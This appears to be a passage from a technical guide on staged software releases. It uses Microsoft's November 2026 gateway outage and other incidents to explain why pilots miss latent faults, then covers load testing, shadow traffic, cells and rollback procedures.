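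Microsoft's final report (2026) on incident MO1550821 traces the outage to a latent defect in the Windows configuration of the gateway servers through which Exchange Online, the company's email service, received its traffic. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft wrote for the gateways and began to release in July, and ordinary Windows computers did not have the defect. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that the update "went through safe deployment" and reached the whole world over several weeks without any problems. It then ran everywhere for more than three months without trouble.

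Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect for much the same reason as in the invented gateway example. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, and Lamanna said the tests had tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores. The test traffic also differed from real traffic, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

El Cronista (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) give the main times from the final report.

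| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to release the fix that contains the defect |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Customers begin to lose access |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers conclude that servers are missing, and that traffic has not surged |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the faulty change on part of the gateway |
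| 13 November, 16:10 | The effect on customers ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect. A network routing problem in the eastern United States made connections to Teams time out, so Teams traffic automatically failed over to a backup, the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was offline. North American traffic then reached its daily peak about 15 hours after the failover.

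The preliminary report attributed the missing 14% to an "unrelated issue from the previous day", as quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The final report attributes it to planned maintenance. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* adds that Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service at the time. If so, a routine release helped expose a defect from a much earlier release by temporarily taking machines out of service.

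Some servers then stopped responding, and Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to the remaining servers, which became overloaded in turn. This is a cascading failure, in which the load from failed machines makes others fail too. When North American capacity ran out, the traffic moved to other regions and the problem spread there. Lamanna said the defect spread across the gateways in less than two hours and that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. In the final report, the 80% figure refers to North America.

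Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of separate units so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. iTnews reports that this separation failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. This second fault may have turned a brief regional problem into a worldwide outage.

The preliminary report mentions isolated server failures in some regions during the 15 hours after the Teams failover. These gave some warning, but isolated failures are routine in a system this large, and the traffic system exists to absorb them. According to IBTimes UK, an internal memo quotes Lamanna as saying that the component had "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. That record covers only the combinations of conditions that occurred in those years, so it does not prove that the component was resilient.

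Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, as well as a cyberattack.

### Why the combination mattered

Two conditions that are harmless separately can together cause an outage. In a hypothetical example, a gateway has 10,000 newer machines, each of which fails above 130% of its normal load.

| Condition | Load on each working machine |
|---|---|
| Normal | 100% |
| 15% more traffic | 115% |
| 14% fewer machines | 1 ÷ 0.86 = 116% |
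| Both together | 1.15 ÷ 0.86 = 134% |

An engineer who tested each condition separately would find a comfortable margin both times. Lamanna's statement that the loss of capacity "had no impact on its own" and the gateway's clean record since July are both consistent with this.

The failure did not appear in three months at full scale, a larger and longer trial than any pilot, because the extra traffic and the maintenance rarely coincide. Suppose the extra traffic arrives on 2% of days and the maintenance takes place on 5%, independently. Both then happen on 0.1% of days, so a run of 100 days has only about a 10% chance of including such a day. Running the change on 10,000 machines instead of 100 does not raise that chance, because all the machines go through the same days.

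The two conditions may not be independent. One network fault could both divert traffic and put machines out of service, so an operator who multiplies their probabilities will usually underestimate how often they occur together.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

A cascade can continue after the conditions that started it have ended. Once 2,400 of the invented gateway's machines have failed, the remaining 7,600 will carry 132% of their normal load and keep failing, even if the extra traffic stops and the maintenance ends. When only 2,000 are left, each carries five times its normal load, and so would any machine that an engineer restarted and put back into service. To recover, the operator has to bring back several thousand machines at nearly the same time or turn most users away until enough machines are running.

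*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) names this pattern. In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same loop. They call a system stable if it recovers from a disturbance by itself, and vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough disturbance would push it into the bad state. Many operators run their systems in the vulnerable state on purpose, because they get more work out of the same machines.

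Retries are a common source of such loops. Without the extra queries from the connection patch, the shared database in the earlier example answers 80,000 queries a second and can answer 100,000. A new patch makes each machine repeat a query once if no answer arrives within a second. Normally the database answers almost every query in time, so the patch adds almost no queries.

If the network drops out for ten seconds, every query times out and every patched machine sends its queries twice. If the total exceeds 100,000 a second, the database falls behind, answers arrive too late, and the machines keep repeating their queries after the network has recovered.

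| Machines with the retry patch | Queries a second just after the interruption | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,800 | The database recovers |
| 5% | 84,000 | The database recovers |
| 25% | 100,000 | The database is at its limit |
| 50% | 120,000 | The overload continues |
| 100% | 160,000 | The overload continues |

An operator could deliberately cut the network during the 1% stage, see the service recover within seconds, and reasonably conclude that the patch was safe. At 50%, the same interruption would cause an outage that would not end on its own. After a full release, the operator would have to cut demand from 80,000 queries a second to below 50,000, so that the doubled total fell under 100,000. Most pilots would not include an interruption, and without one the measurements look healthy at every stage.

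The main evidence that this happens in practice is *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), which identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in public incident reports. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in the previous decade were of this type. Retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty release or configuration, so a bad change can trigger the loop as well as create it. Companies mostly publish reports on large outages, so the study can't show how common these failures are among incidents of all sizes.

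Huang and colleagues also classify triggers, and the loops that follow them, by whether they add load or remove capacity. In the Microsoft case of November 2026, the Teams failover added load and the maintenance removed capacity. The loop then removed more capacity, because each failed server left fewer to share the traffic.

The outage fits the rest of the definition fairly well. Teams moved back off the faulty gateway and recovered early, and the North American peak passed overnight, yet Exchange Online stayed down until the next afternoon. According to the preliminary report, servers that engineers restored "[became] unresponsive again upon receiving traffic". Engineers restored service by both removing the defect and managing the load, so it isn't certain that a sharp cut in traffic alone would have been enough.

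### Code that no request has triggered

Some faults stay hidden in a pilot, whatever the load, because the faulty code never runs. CrowdStrike's miscount of input fields was harmless for months for this reason.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 happened in the same way on a larger system. Service Control is the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to Google Cloud's incident report, engineers added extra quota checks to this program on 29 May and released them region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed during the rollout, so the release passed in every region without the new code being tested.

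At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. The tables hold quota rules for the whole world, so copies reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no error handling, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the fault, and Cloudflare did much the same five months later. Google's report states that with a feature flag, engineers could have turned on the new checks gradually, starting with internal projects, and would have caught the fault before it affected customers. That seems right, provided that someone had also supplied a policy with blank fields, since well-formed policies would not have triggered the fault.

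Engineers used a switch to turn off the new code and finished within 40 minutes. In the largest regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database tables they depended on. Full recovery in one American region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The copies did not wait for random, lengthening intervals before retrying, which is the usual way to spread out such a rush. This was a second latent defect that also could appear only when a very large number of copies restarted at once.

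Error-handling code is especially likely to stay untested in this way. Say the connection patch includes a section that runs only when a spare database takes over from the main one, which happens twice a year. A two-week pilot has about a 7% chance of including a takeover, whether it covers 100 machines or all 10,000. If it doesn't include one, the section first runs during an emergency, when engineers are least able to deal with a new fault.

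### Old and new versions together

A staged release keeps two versions in service for days or weeks, and some faults occur only while both are running. Each version works alone, so separate tests of either one will pass.

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, SOSP 2021) examined 123 user-reported upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. About two-thirds arose because two versions of the software handled data in incompatible ways. One version might write a record in a format that the other can't read, or the two might interpret the same record differently.

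The damage a patch does can change as more machines receive it. Suppose patched machines save customers' records in a format that unpatched machines can't read, and any machine may write or read any record. If a share s of machines has the patch, a new record is in the new format with probability s, and the machine that reads it is unpatched with probability 1 − s. The share of reads that fail is therefore s × (1 − s).

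| Machines with the patch | New records that fail when read |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | None |

A 1% failure rate is large enough to notice, but the errors appear in the control group, as they did in CloudKitchens' outages, because the old version can't read data that the new version saved. The failures stop once the new version is fully deployed, so a test of the finished release would not find them. They would return in a rollback, when the old version would have to read that data again.

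Some harmful mixtures of patched and unpatched machines are rare in a small pilot. Suppose the service keeps customers' sessions on groups of three machines, and a group fails only if exactly two of its members have the patch. If a share s of machines is chosen at random for the patch, each group has a 3 × s² × (1 − s) probability of failing. With about 3,333 groups, a 1% pilot produces one harmful mixture on average, and there is about a 37% chance that it produces none. At 25%, about 470 groups have the mixture, and at 50%, about 1,250 do. The operator would see perhaps one failure in the first stage and a serious outage in the third.

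More encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 123 failures needed more than three machines to reproduce, and close to 90% were deterministic, meaning they happened every time under the same conditions. The hard part is combining the right versions, data and operations, and adding more machines helps little. Using a tool they built to run old and new versions side by side, the researchers found 20 previously unknown upgrade failures in four systems. The study covers failures that users of open-source software reported, so its proportions may differ from those inside a company that controls every machine.

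### Which failures more sampling can reveal

More sampling can mean more machines, more requests or more days, and each helps detect different failures. For example, widening a release will reveal that a database cannot handle the added load, but only by overloading it.

| Failure class | Hidden condition | Does more sampling help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fault on any machine | Enough requests | Yes; about 3/p requests give a 95% chance of meeting it |
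| Exhausted shared resource | Enough updated machines to use up the spare room | More days at 1% don't; a wider stage does, by causing the failure |
| Cost that grows with the square of the number of machines | A large enough cluster or pilot group | Not on small clusters, however long they run |
| Failure delayed by a cache | Expiry of the stored answers | More time does; more machines don't |
| Lock contention | Load on one machine above a certain limit | Not at normal load, even with every machine included |
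| Cascade from combined conditions | Extra traffic and missing machines at the same time | Only if they coincide during the pilot, which may take years |
| Metastable failure | A feedback loop strong enough to continue, and a trigger to start it | Not without a trigger; at 1% even a trigger may do no lasting harm |
| Code that no request has triggered | A particular setting, input or event | Not until it occurs |
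| Incompatible old and new versions | A particular mixture of versions, or data passing between them | Sometimes; the way the versions meet matters more than their number |

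## Making the pilot resemble full production

If a small pilot can't produce the condition that triggers a fault, the operator can often create it deliberately, for example by overloading the pilot machines or cutting off their database. When that would put too many users at risk, a calculation or an emulated cluster may reveal the fault first.

### Sending the pilot machines more traffic

In the invented gateway, the newer machines usually handle 10,000 requests a second and have a limit of 13,000. The ordinary stages don't bring them to that limit, but the operator can do so by setting the load balancer to send the pilot machines more than their usual share of requests.

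*Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that Facebook has used to load whole data centres by shifting live user traffic towards one or more of them in steps. After each step, the system checks response times and error rates to determine the next shift. The tests exposed shortages of capacity, poor load balancing and software regressions, which are changes that make a program slower or less reliable. According to *Kraken*, simulating the load is hardly feasible for a service whose traffic, software and dependencies keep changing. *How LinkedIn determines the capacity limits of its services using live traffic* (Xia and Rao, 2017) describes similar tests.

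For a single release, the operator first chooses a target load. Maintenance and extra traffic together could raise the gateway machines to 134% of their normal load, so 140% is sensible. The operator then raises the load on 100 pilot machines and 100 control machines together, in steps of about 5 percentage points. If only the pilot machines fail, the change is probably at fault. If both groups fail, the limit existed before the change.

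Raising the load in small steps matters because a lock shows little sign of trouble before it reaches its limit. This lock can pass 13,000 requests a second. At 13,400, the queue grows by 400 requests each second, so after a minute 24,000 are waiting and a new request takes almost two seconds. If the load jumped straight to 15,000, the delay after a minute would be about nine seconds.

If all 100 pilot machines stop responding, the other 9,900 take over their traffic, and each carries only about 1% more than normal. Some requests would fail, but the test shouldn't start a cascade. The test has to include the machines with the most cores, since the older ones never reach the lock's limit.

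Load concentration does not bring the load on the shared database closer to that of full production. Moving requests between machines leaves the total number of queries unchanged, and the connection patch sends 5 extra queries a second no matter how busy the machine is.

### Updating one complete cell

A cell is a complete, isolated copy of the service, with its own machines and database and a fixed share of the customers. When every machine in one cell runs the new version, the cell's database gets the same demand per machine as it would after a full release.

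Suppose the operator splits the invented service into 20 cells of 500 machines. Each cell has its own database, which can answer 5,000 queries a second and answers 4,000 at the peak, leaving room for 1,000 more. The connection patch uses up that spare capacity when the 200th machine in the cell receives it, and the database failure affects 5% of customers. In the undivided service, the database would fail when the 4,000th machine received the patch, and every customer would lose service.

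Problems also become visible earlier. With 100 patched machines spread across the undivided service, the database was only 3% slower. With all 100 in one cell, the database runs at 90% of capacity instead of 80%, which doubles its response time by the same queueing formula.

Cells can also prevent some failures. If each patched machine messages every other patched machine in its cell once a second, the 20 cells together send about 5 million messages a second, whereas the undivided service would send 100 million.

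The operator should update the chosen cell gradually, because a cell holds more users than a 1% pilot. If the patch made one request in five fail for half an hour, about 208,000 requests would fail in a full cell, compared with 42,000 on 100 machines. A smaller cell would reduce the damage but, like OpenAI's test cluster, could be too small to show some faults. The first cell should have as many machines as the largest cell and a typical mix of customers.

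Cells make statistical comparison harder. The natural control group is the other 19 cells, but each has different customers, and a harmless release has a 1 in 20 chance of landing in whichever cell looks worst that day. Comparing the updated cell with its own past results as well helps. Cells are also expensive, because each needs its own spare capacity and can't use another cell's.

Cells that share components, such as a load balancer or configuration system, are not fully isolated, because a failure in one cell can spread through those components to all the others. The separation between Microsoft's gateway units failed in November 2026.

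### Shadow traffic, step by step

A typical shadow-traffic procedure for the connection patch would be:

1. Start 100 extra machines with the patch and keep them out of the load balancer's list, so that no user reaches them.
2. Copy 1% of incoming requests and tag each copy, so that every later system can recognise it.
3. Send the copies without waiting for answers, and drop them if the new version falls behind. Otherwise a slow patch would slow down real users.
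4. Let the copies read from the real database, but redirect anything they write and any call to an outside company.
5. Compare each answer with the old version's answer, then discard it.
6. Increase the copies per machine to 140% of normal load, which tests for overload without failing any user's request.

Some answers differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp. The operator can find these differences by also sending copies to a second machine on the old version. Any field that differs between the two machines running the old version is noise.

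The 100 extra machines send the database about 1,300 queries a second at the peak, 800 for the copied requests and 500 for the patch's connection checks. The database can handle this because it has room for 20,000. Copying all traffic could add 80,000 queries a second, not counting the checks, so a full-scale shadow test needs a second database.

Requests that write data are hard to copy because each way of handling the copy spoils the test. Suppose a customer adds a book to a basket and then opens the basket. If the copied request also writes to the real database, the customer may get two books. If the operator discards the copy's write but lets the new version read the real database, the new version finds the book that the old version saved, so the test doesn't show whether the new version would have saved it correctly.

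Running copied requests against a duplicate database keeps them from changing real records, but the duplicate soon becomes inaccurate. If it receives only 1% of requests, it misses the changes made by the other 99%, and customers' baskets no longer match those in the real database. Copying every request from 1% of customers works better than copying 1% of all requests, though stock levels and other shared records still drift apart.

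Copied requests cause more trouble when they go to other companies. A card company can't tell a copied payment from a real one, so it may charge the customer twice. Many payment systems prevent this by accepting a unique code with each request and ignoring repeats of that code. But the card company would return its stored answer to the first request, so the copy wouldn't test a new payment. A simulated card company avoids charges but may not behave like the real one.

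Replayed requests can do damage even when they only read data. At Meta, they crashed a shared ranking service, so the systems a shadow test depends on need health checks too.

### Multiplying before widening

Extrapolation uses a small stage to predict what the full release will demand from each shared system. The operator measures the extra demand *a* from one updated machine, multiplies it by the number of machines *N*, and compares the result with the spare room at the busiest time. If *C* is the capacity and *P* the peak demand, a cautious rule is to widen the release only if

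N × a ≤ ½ × (C − P)

The half is a margin for busier days and measurement errors. Here are invented measurements for the connection patch at 1%.

| Shared resource | Old version, per machine | Patched, per machine | Extra for 10,000 machines | Spare at the peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries a second | 8 | 13 | 50,000 | 20,000 | Stop |
| Open database connections | 0.2 | 3 | 28,000 | 60,000 | Pass |
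| New connections a second | 2 | About 0 | 20,000 fewer | Not needed | Pass |
| Log storage, gigabytes a day | 1 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Pass |

The patch almost eliminates new connections, as its author intended, but it adds too many queries. At 5 extra queries per machine, the rule allows only 2,000 patched machines, so the release should stop before the 25% stage. The calculation takes almost no effort, but somebody has to list the shared resources and can easily leave one out, as OpenAI did with its control plane.

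Multiplication also magnifies measurement errors. If the query rate varies between machines with a standard deviation of 2 queries a second, the difference between the averages of 100 pilot and 100 control machines has a standard error of 0.28. Multiplying by 10,000 gives a 95% margin of error of about 5,500 queries a second either way. A patch that appeared to add no queries could therefore use up all the spare capacity on the busiest Monday, which is 5,000 queries a second. Tagging the patch's own queries and counting them directly avoids most of this error.

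Linear extrapolation assumes that the extra demand per machine stays the same as the release grows, which the operator can check after the second stage. Suppose each patched machine adds 5.1 queries a second when 100 are patched and 5.5 when 500 are. The increase is 0.001 for each added machine, so if that trend continues, each machine would add about 15 queries a second at 10,000 machines, or about 150,000 in total. Multiplying the first stage's 5.1 by 10,000 would have predicted only 51,000. A rise from 5.1 to 5.5 is easy to dismiss as noise, so it's worth measuring precisely.

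The operator should extrapolate demand and compare it with capacity, rather than extrapolate response times. The database is 3% slower at 1% deployment. At full deployment it would be unable to keep up with demand, but multiplying the slowdown by 100 suggests only that responses would take four times as long.

The method also can't predict demand that hasn't started. For example, retries add almost no load until queries time out, and lookups may stay low until a cache expires.

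### Emulating a large cluster on one computer

Some slowdowns come from loops in the code that take longer as the cluster grows, and engineers can look for these loops before any release. In *ScaleCheck*, Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019) collected 55 bugs that users of seven open-source systems had reported from clusters of 100 to 1,900 machines. Loops over data that grows with the cluster caused 52 of them. *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems* (2022) extended the study to more than 350 faults in 10 systems.

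A bug in the Cassandra database shows that calculation isn't always enough. Cassandra's nodes exchange messages about which of them are alive. While a large cluster was starting up, the work of processing one message grew with the cube of the number of nodes. Messages piled up, updates arrived late, and nodes declared healthy neighbours dead thousands of times. The message system was supposed to scale, and the developers had tried to do the calculations, but the design didn't account for processing time.

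One of ScaleCheck's two parts grows a cluster to about 30 nodes, records which in-memory lists grow with it, and finds the loops that run through those lists. This gives engineers a ranked list of code to test, although many of the loops are harmless.

The other part runs hundreds of nodes inside a single program on one computer. The nodes compete for its processor, which creates delays a real cluster wouldn't have. With 256 nodes, the Cassandra bug caused about 2,000 false reports of dead nodes on real machines and 21,000 in the simple emulation. Stuardo and colleagues therefore recorded the result and duration of each processor-heavy calculation in an earlier run. In later runs, the program waits for the recorded time and then uses the recorded result, so the processor stays free. This brought the emulation close to the real cluster.

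Running up to 512 nodes on a 16-core PC, ScaleCheck reproduced 10 known bugs, none of which showed symptoms below 64 nodes. It also found four new bugs. In one, removing a single node from a 512-node Cassandra cluster caused almost 100,000 false reports. In another, the main server of the file system HDFS stopped responding for more than 40 seconds. The HDFS developers had been looking for that bug for four weeks, after it affected a customer.

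Adapting each system took only 179 to 918 lines of code. Writing the tests took longer, because engineers had to work out by hand how to make each loop run. By publication, they had tested 57 of the 131 suspect loops in Cassandra and 64 of the 92 in HDFS. A language model could probably speed up the test writing now.

The method covers cluster size but not heavy traffic or large amounts of data, and 512 nodes are far fewer than 10,000. It would suit the invented service better after the split into cells, because one cell has 500 machines.

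### Setting off rare code on purpose

During a pilot, a coverage tool can record which lines of a patch have run. If 52 of the connection patch's 60 lines have run after a day, the pilot hasn't tested the other eight, which might handle the switch from the main database to a spare. A list of untested lines is especially useful for AI-written code, which may have no author to ask.

The operator then triggers the event, first in a test environment and then on a few pilot machines. For the connection patch, that means closing idle connections, restarting the database and forcing a takeover. The pilot should also include adding and removing machines. In the study by Stuardo and colleagues, 40 of the bugs were in operational work of this kind and only 12 were in users' routine reads and writes.

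A line of code that has run once may still fail on different data, as in the CrowdStrike case. For every new input, engineers should test a missing value, a blank, one value too many and the largest value allowed. Such tests would have exposed the failures caused by Google's blank policy fields and Cloudflare's oversized file, but they can't cover inputs that nobody thought of.

### Rehearsing failover with machines removed

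A failover rehearsal tests whether the new version keeps working when other machines are lost. In a 500-machine cell, the operator removes 70 machines and then adds 15% more traffic, which brings the rest to the same 134% of normal load. Extra traffic is hard to bring in if customers' data ties them to their own cells. Removing 128 machines produces the same load per machine without extra traffic, because losing *d* machines out of *N* increases the load on each remaining machine by a fraction *d*/(*N* − *d*). However, removing machines does not increase the database's load.

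A rehearsal like this would have been a fair test of Microsoft's gateway. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the three conditions behind the November outage were together within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

A failed rehearsal at peak load hurts many users, while a rehearsal at night may miss the problem. Suppose every machine in a cell has the earlier patch that repeats unanswered queries. At the peak, a ten-second network interruption doubles the load from 4,000 queries a second to 8,000, and the cell's database, which can handle 5,000, stays overloaded. At night, the load is perhaps 2,000 and doubles to only 4,000, so the database recovers and the patch appears safe.

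Shadow traffic can avoid this problem. At night the operator adds 2,000 copied read queries a second to the 2,000 real ones, using machines that run the same patch, and then cuts the network for ten seconds. The same overload occurs as at the peak, but fewer users are awake to notice. The operator can also end it by switching off the copies, which brings the total down to 4,000 and lets the database catch up.

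Nobody can rehearse every combination of conditions, because just ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. It makes sense to start with routine conditions that can easily coincide, such as maintenance, a failover and the daily peak.

### What Microsoft said it would change

After the November outage, Microsoft announced changes that mostly limit how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook outage* (2026) lists four changes. Microsoft will change how it distributes traffic so that one failure doesn't cascade, make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity, and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. According to 365Fanatic, some of the work runs into 2027 and some has no date yet.

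Internal memos describe a programme called Code Red. Its five streams of work include faster recovery and load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the rest still get answers. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* adds that Microsoft will partition traffic geographically and use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on system health. The company wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour.

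Windows Central's conclusion that similar outages shouldn't happen again if Microsoft completes its list of fixes seems too optimistic. Partitioned capacity would probably have kept the extra Teams traffic from using up Exchange Online's share, and load shedding addresses the loop that kept restored servers failing. But Microsoft already had thousands of separate units, and smaller zones help only if the separation works. Even then, a latent defect could still bring down one zone. Load testing the machines with the most cores, at the load they would carry after a failover, is a more direct way to find such a defect before it causes an outage.

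One of the new goals conflicts with long pilots. IBTimes UK reports that the executive in charge of the Microsoft 365 core wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour, compared with five to six days for a recent urgent fix. Even if engineers wrote the fix instantly, an hour would allow only four 15-minute stages. Those stages would be long enough to catch a crash that takes five minutes to appear, but not a slow memory leak or a fault that appears only at the daily peak in use.

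### A pilot plan for the connection patch

The plan below assumes that the operator has split the invented service into 20 cells.

| When | What the operator does | Failure class it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Emulates a 500-machine cell | Costs that grow faster than the number of machines |
| Before release | Closes idle connections and forces a database takeover in a test environment | Code that no request has triggered |
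| Day 1 | Sends shadow traffic to 100 extra machines, overnight and through the peak | Common crashes and wrong answers |
| Day 2 | Patches 100 machines in one cell and multiplies their demand on each shared system | Exhausted shared resources |
| Day 3 | Raises those machines and 100 control machines to 140% of normal load | Lock contention |
| Days 4 to 10 | Patches the whole cell in steps and keeps it running for a week | Rarer faults, memory leaks, expired caches, and old and new versions together |
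| Two nights in that week | Interrupts the network with copied traffic added, then removes 128 machines | Metastable failures and cascades |
| Days 11 to 13 | Widens the release to 5, 10 and 20 cells, one day each | Demand on systems that all cells share |

The patch's first pilot ends on day 2 because its database queries, multiplied up to full production, would be more than the database can handle. The operator asks the model for a version that checks its connections once every ten seconds. In full production, this version would add 1,000 queries a second, which is 5% of the database's spare capacity, or 20% on the busiest Monday. The revised patch starts the pilot again from the beginning because it is different code.

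Nearly two weeks is too long for most of the 50 changes the team makes each day. Only changes with a large blast radius justify the whole plan. For the rest, the multiplication and the coverage record take little enough effort to use every time.

The pilot can still miss some failures. The single cell handles about 350 million requests during its week, which gives a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one request in 117 million, but the pilot will probably miss rarer faults. The rehearsals cover two conditions out of many, and the second increases the load on the machines but not on the database. The load balancer and other systems that all cells share don't face full demand until day 13, so until then the operator can rely only on the extrapolation. Payments aren't tested realistically until day 2, when the first real customers pay through the patched machines.

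## Stopping and undoing a release

When the pilot group starts failing, the operator usually doesn't know why. AWS advises reducing the harm to customers before finding out whether the release caused it. The team can only do this if it decided beforehand what would count as failure and how to respond. The procedure for the connection patch could run as follows.

1. Fix the stop rule before release. Roll back if the patched machines fail at least 0.5 percentage points more requests than the control group for three minutes, or if their measurements stop arriving. Alert an engineer if the shared database passes 90% of its capacity.
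2. Halt the widening. Hold other releases to the same machines too, because a second change would make the results harder to read.
3. Save the evidence that a restart would destroy, such as memory contents and recent logs. Leave two patched machines running without traffic so that engineers can examine them.
4. Return the pilot group to the old version. Take its machines out of the load balancer's list first, which protects users within seconds, and then reinstall.
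5. Confirm recovery. Errors should fall to the control group's level. If they don't, either something else caused them or the patch has left damage behind.
6. Keep the evidence in one place, with the times of each action and the request that produced the patch.

Writing the rollback rule in advance prevents an argument about whether a failure is bad enough to matter. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends starting rollback automatically on predefined conditions. Missing measurements should count as a failure, since a crashed program may send none. According to AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback*, the company's configuration tool rolls back when an alarm goes off or has too little data, but not if someone has disabled the alarm's actions. Before each release, it is worth checking that those actions are enabled.

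During a large failure, evidence quickly ends up in many different places. IBTimes UK reports that in Microsoft's November 2026 outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, and diagnostic data was spread across several tracking systems.

### What each minute costs

The number of requests exposed to a bad release is the share of traffic it receives, multiplied by the requests per minute and by the minutes needed to detect and undo it. The invented service handles about 694,000 requests a minute. Suppose the operator finds a fault after 10 minutes and needs another 20 to roll back. The bad version keeps serving users until the rollback is complete, and one in five of the requests it handles fails.

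| Share of machines | Requests exposed before detection | Requests exposed during rollback | Total exposed | Failed requests | Customers with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69,000 | 139,000 | 208,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 25% | 1.7 million | 3.5 million | 5.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 100% | 6.9 million | 13.9 million | 20.8 million | 4.2 million | 3.4 million |

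The last column assumes 10 million customers who each make 100 requests a day at random times. At 100%, some customers experience more than one failure.

Two-thirds of the exposure comes after detection, so halving the rollback time would reduce exposure twice as much as halving the detection time. When the release is on 1% of machines, the operator can avoid almost all of the exposure after detection by taking those machines out of service, because the others then carry only 1% more traffic. At 25%, the others would carry a third more traffic, which may exceed their capacity. At 100%, no machines are left on the old version to take the traffic.

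An operator can pay to keep some machines running the old version. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes running it alongside the new one until the bake time ends, so that traffic can return to it immediately. For the invented service, this would require 10,000 extra machines after a full release.

Without them, the operator has to reinstall in batches. AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* mentions a fast rollback that replaces 33% of the machines. If those machines stop serving while they restart, the rest carry 1.5 times their normal load. The machines in the invented gateway fail above 1.3 times their normal load, so they would fail during such a rollback. To stay within that limit, each batch there should include at most 23% of the machines.

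Detection time also depends on the stage. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the pilot must serve about 3 million requests before the fault is noticeable in the error total. That takes nearly 8 hours at 1% of traffic but 18 minutes at 25%. The number of requests exposed before detection is the same at both stages, but a 20-minute rollback exposes 25 times as many at 25% as at 1%, so slow rollback is a good reason to keep stages small.

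### Choosing how to undo it

Rollback is one of several possible responses, and the best choice depends on the evidence and the state of the old version.

| Method | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rollback | A reliable health check, fast-growing harm, and an old version that still works with current data | A false alarm undoes a good release |
| Pause for human judgement | Unclear evidence, or a rollback that could do harm itself | The pilot group may keep failing while somebody decides |
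| Feature flag | The faulty code sits behind a switch, and the old code still works | Faults outside the switched code remain |
| Corrective new release | The old version can no longer run, or has a worse fault such as a security hole | The correction is new code, often written in a hurry |

Pausing a release limits the harm only when the stage is small. If the new version fails one request in five, an hour's pause results in 83,000 failed requests when it serves 1% of traffic and 2.1 million when it serves 25%. A sensible compromise is to alert an engineer and roll back automatically if nobody answers within 15 minutes.

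Automatic rollback can make things worse when installing any version is disruptive. In the Swedish incident of September 2026, a deployment emptied a service's caches at peak hours, and reinstalling the old version might well have emptied them again. Microsoft engineers began reviewing recent deployments at 11:21 UTC, but the company didn't connect the extra traffic with that deployment until 16:30, half an hour after service recovered.

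Turning off a feature flag is usually the fastest way to undo a release, but it also changes the running service. The operator should try it during the 1% stage, when a mistake in the old code path would affect few people.

If the old version works, it is better to go back to it first and then write the correction, so that users aren't left waiting. A model may write a correction within minutes, which makes a corrective release more tempting than it used to be but no safer. *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* (Brooker, 2022) describes such a release as installing a "hopefully fixed new version". That version needs its own pilot.

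### Changes that a rollback cannot reverse

Restoring the old program doesn't bring back deleted records. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business writing in a personal capacity, points out that the same problem affects leaked data, queued requests and half-finished work.

Deleted data may be recoverable from a backup, but restoring a nightly backup loses up to a day of later changes. A safer patch would mark records as deleted, hide them from users and erase them after 30 days. Until then, removing the mark undoes the deletion.

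Sent messages are harder to undo because the recipient already has them. If detection and rollback together take 30 minutes, the operator can hold the pilot group's outgoing newsletters for an hour and delete the faulty ones before they go out. An hour is too long to wait for a password reset, so this delay suits only messages that aren't urgent.

An AI agent, a model that can use tools to carry out tasks, can leave all these kinds of damage in other companies' systems. Restoring the previous model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, changes only what the model does next. For example, an updated agent might order stock from suppliers and schedule a repeat order for every Monday. After a rollback, the first order would still stand and the schedule would keep running. The old model may also read the new one's notes and continue the same plan.

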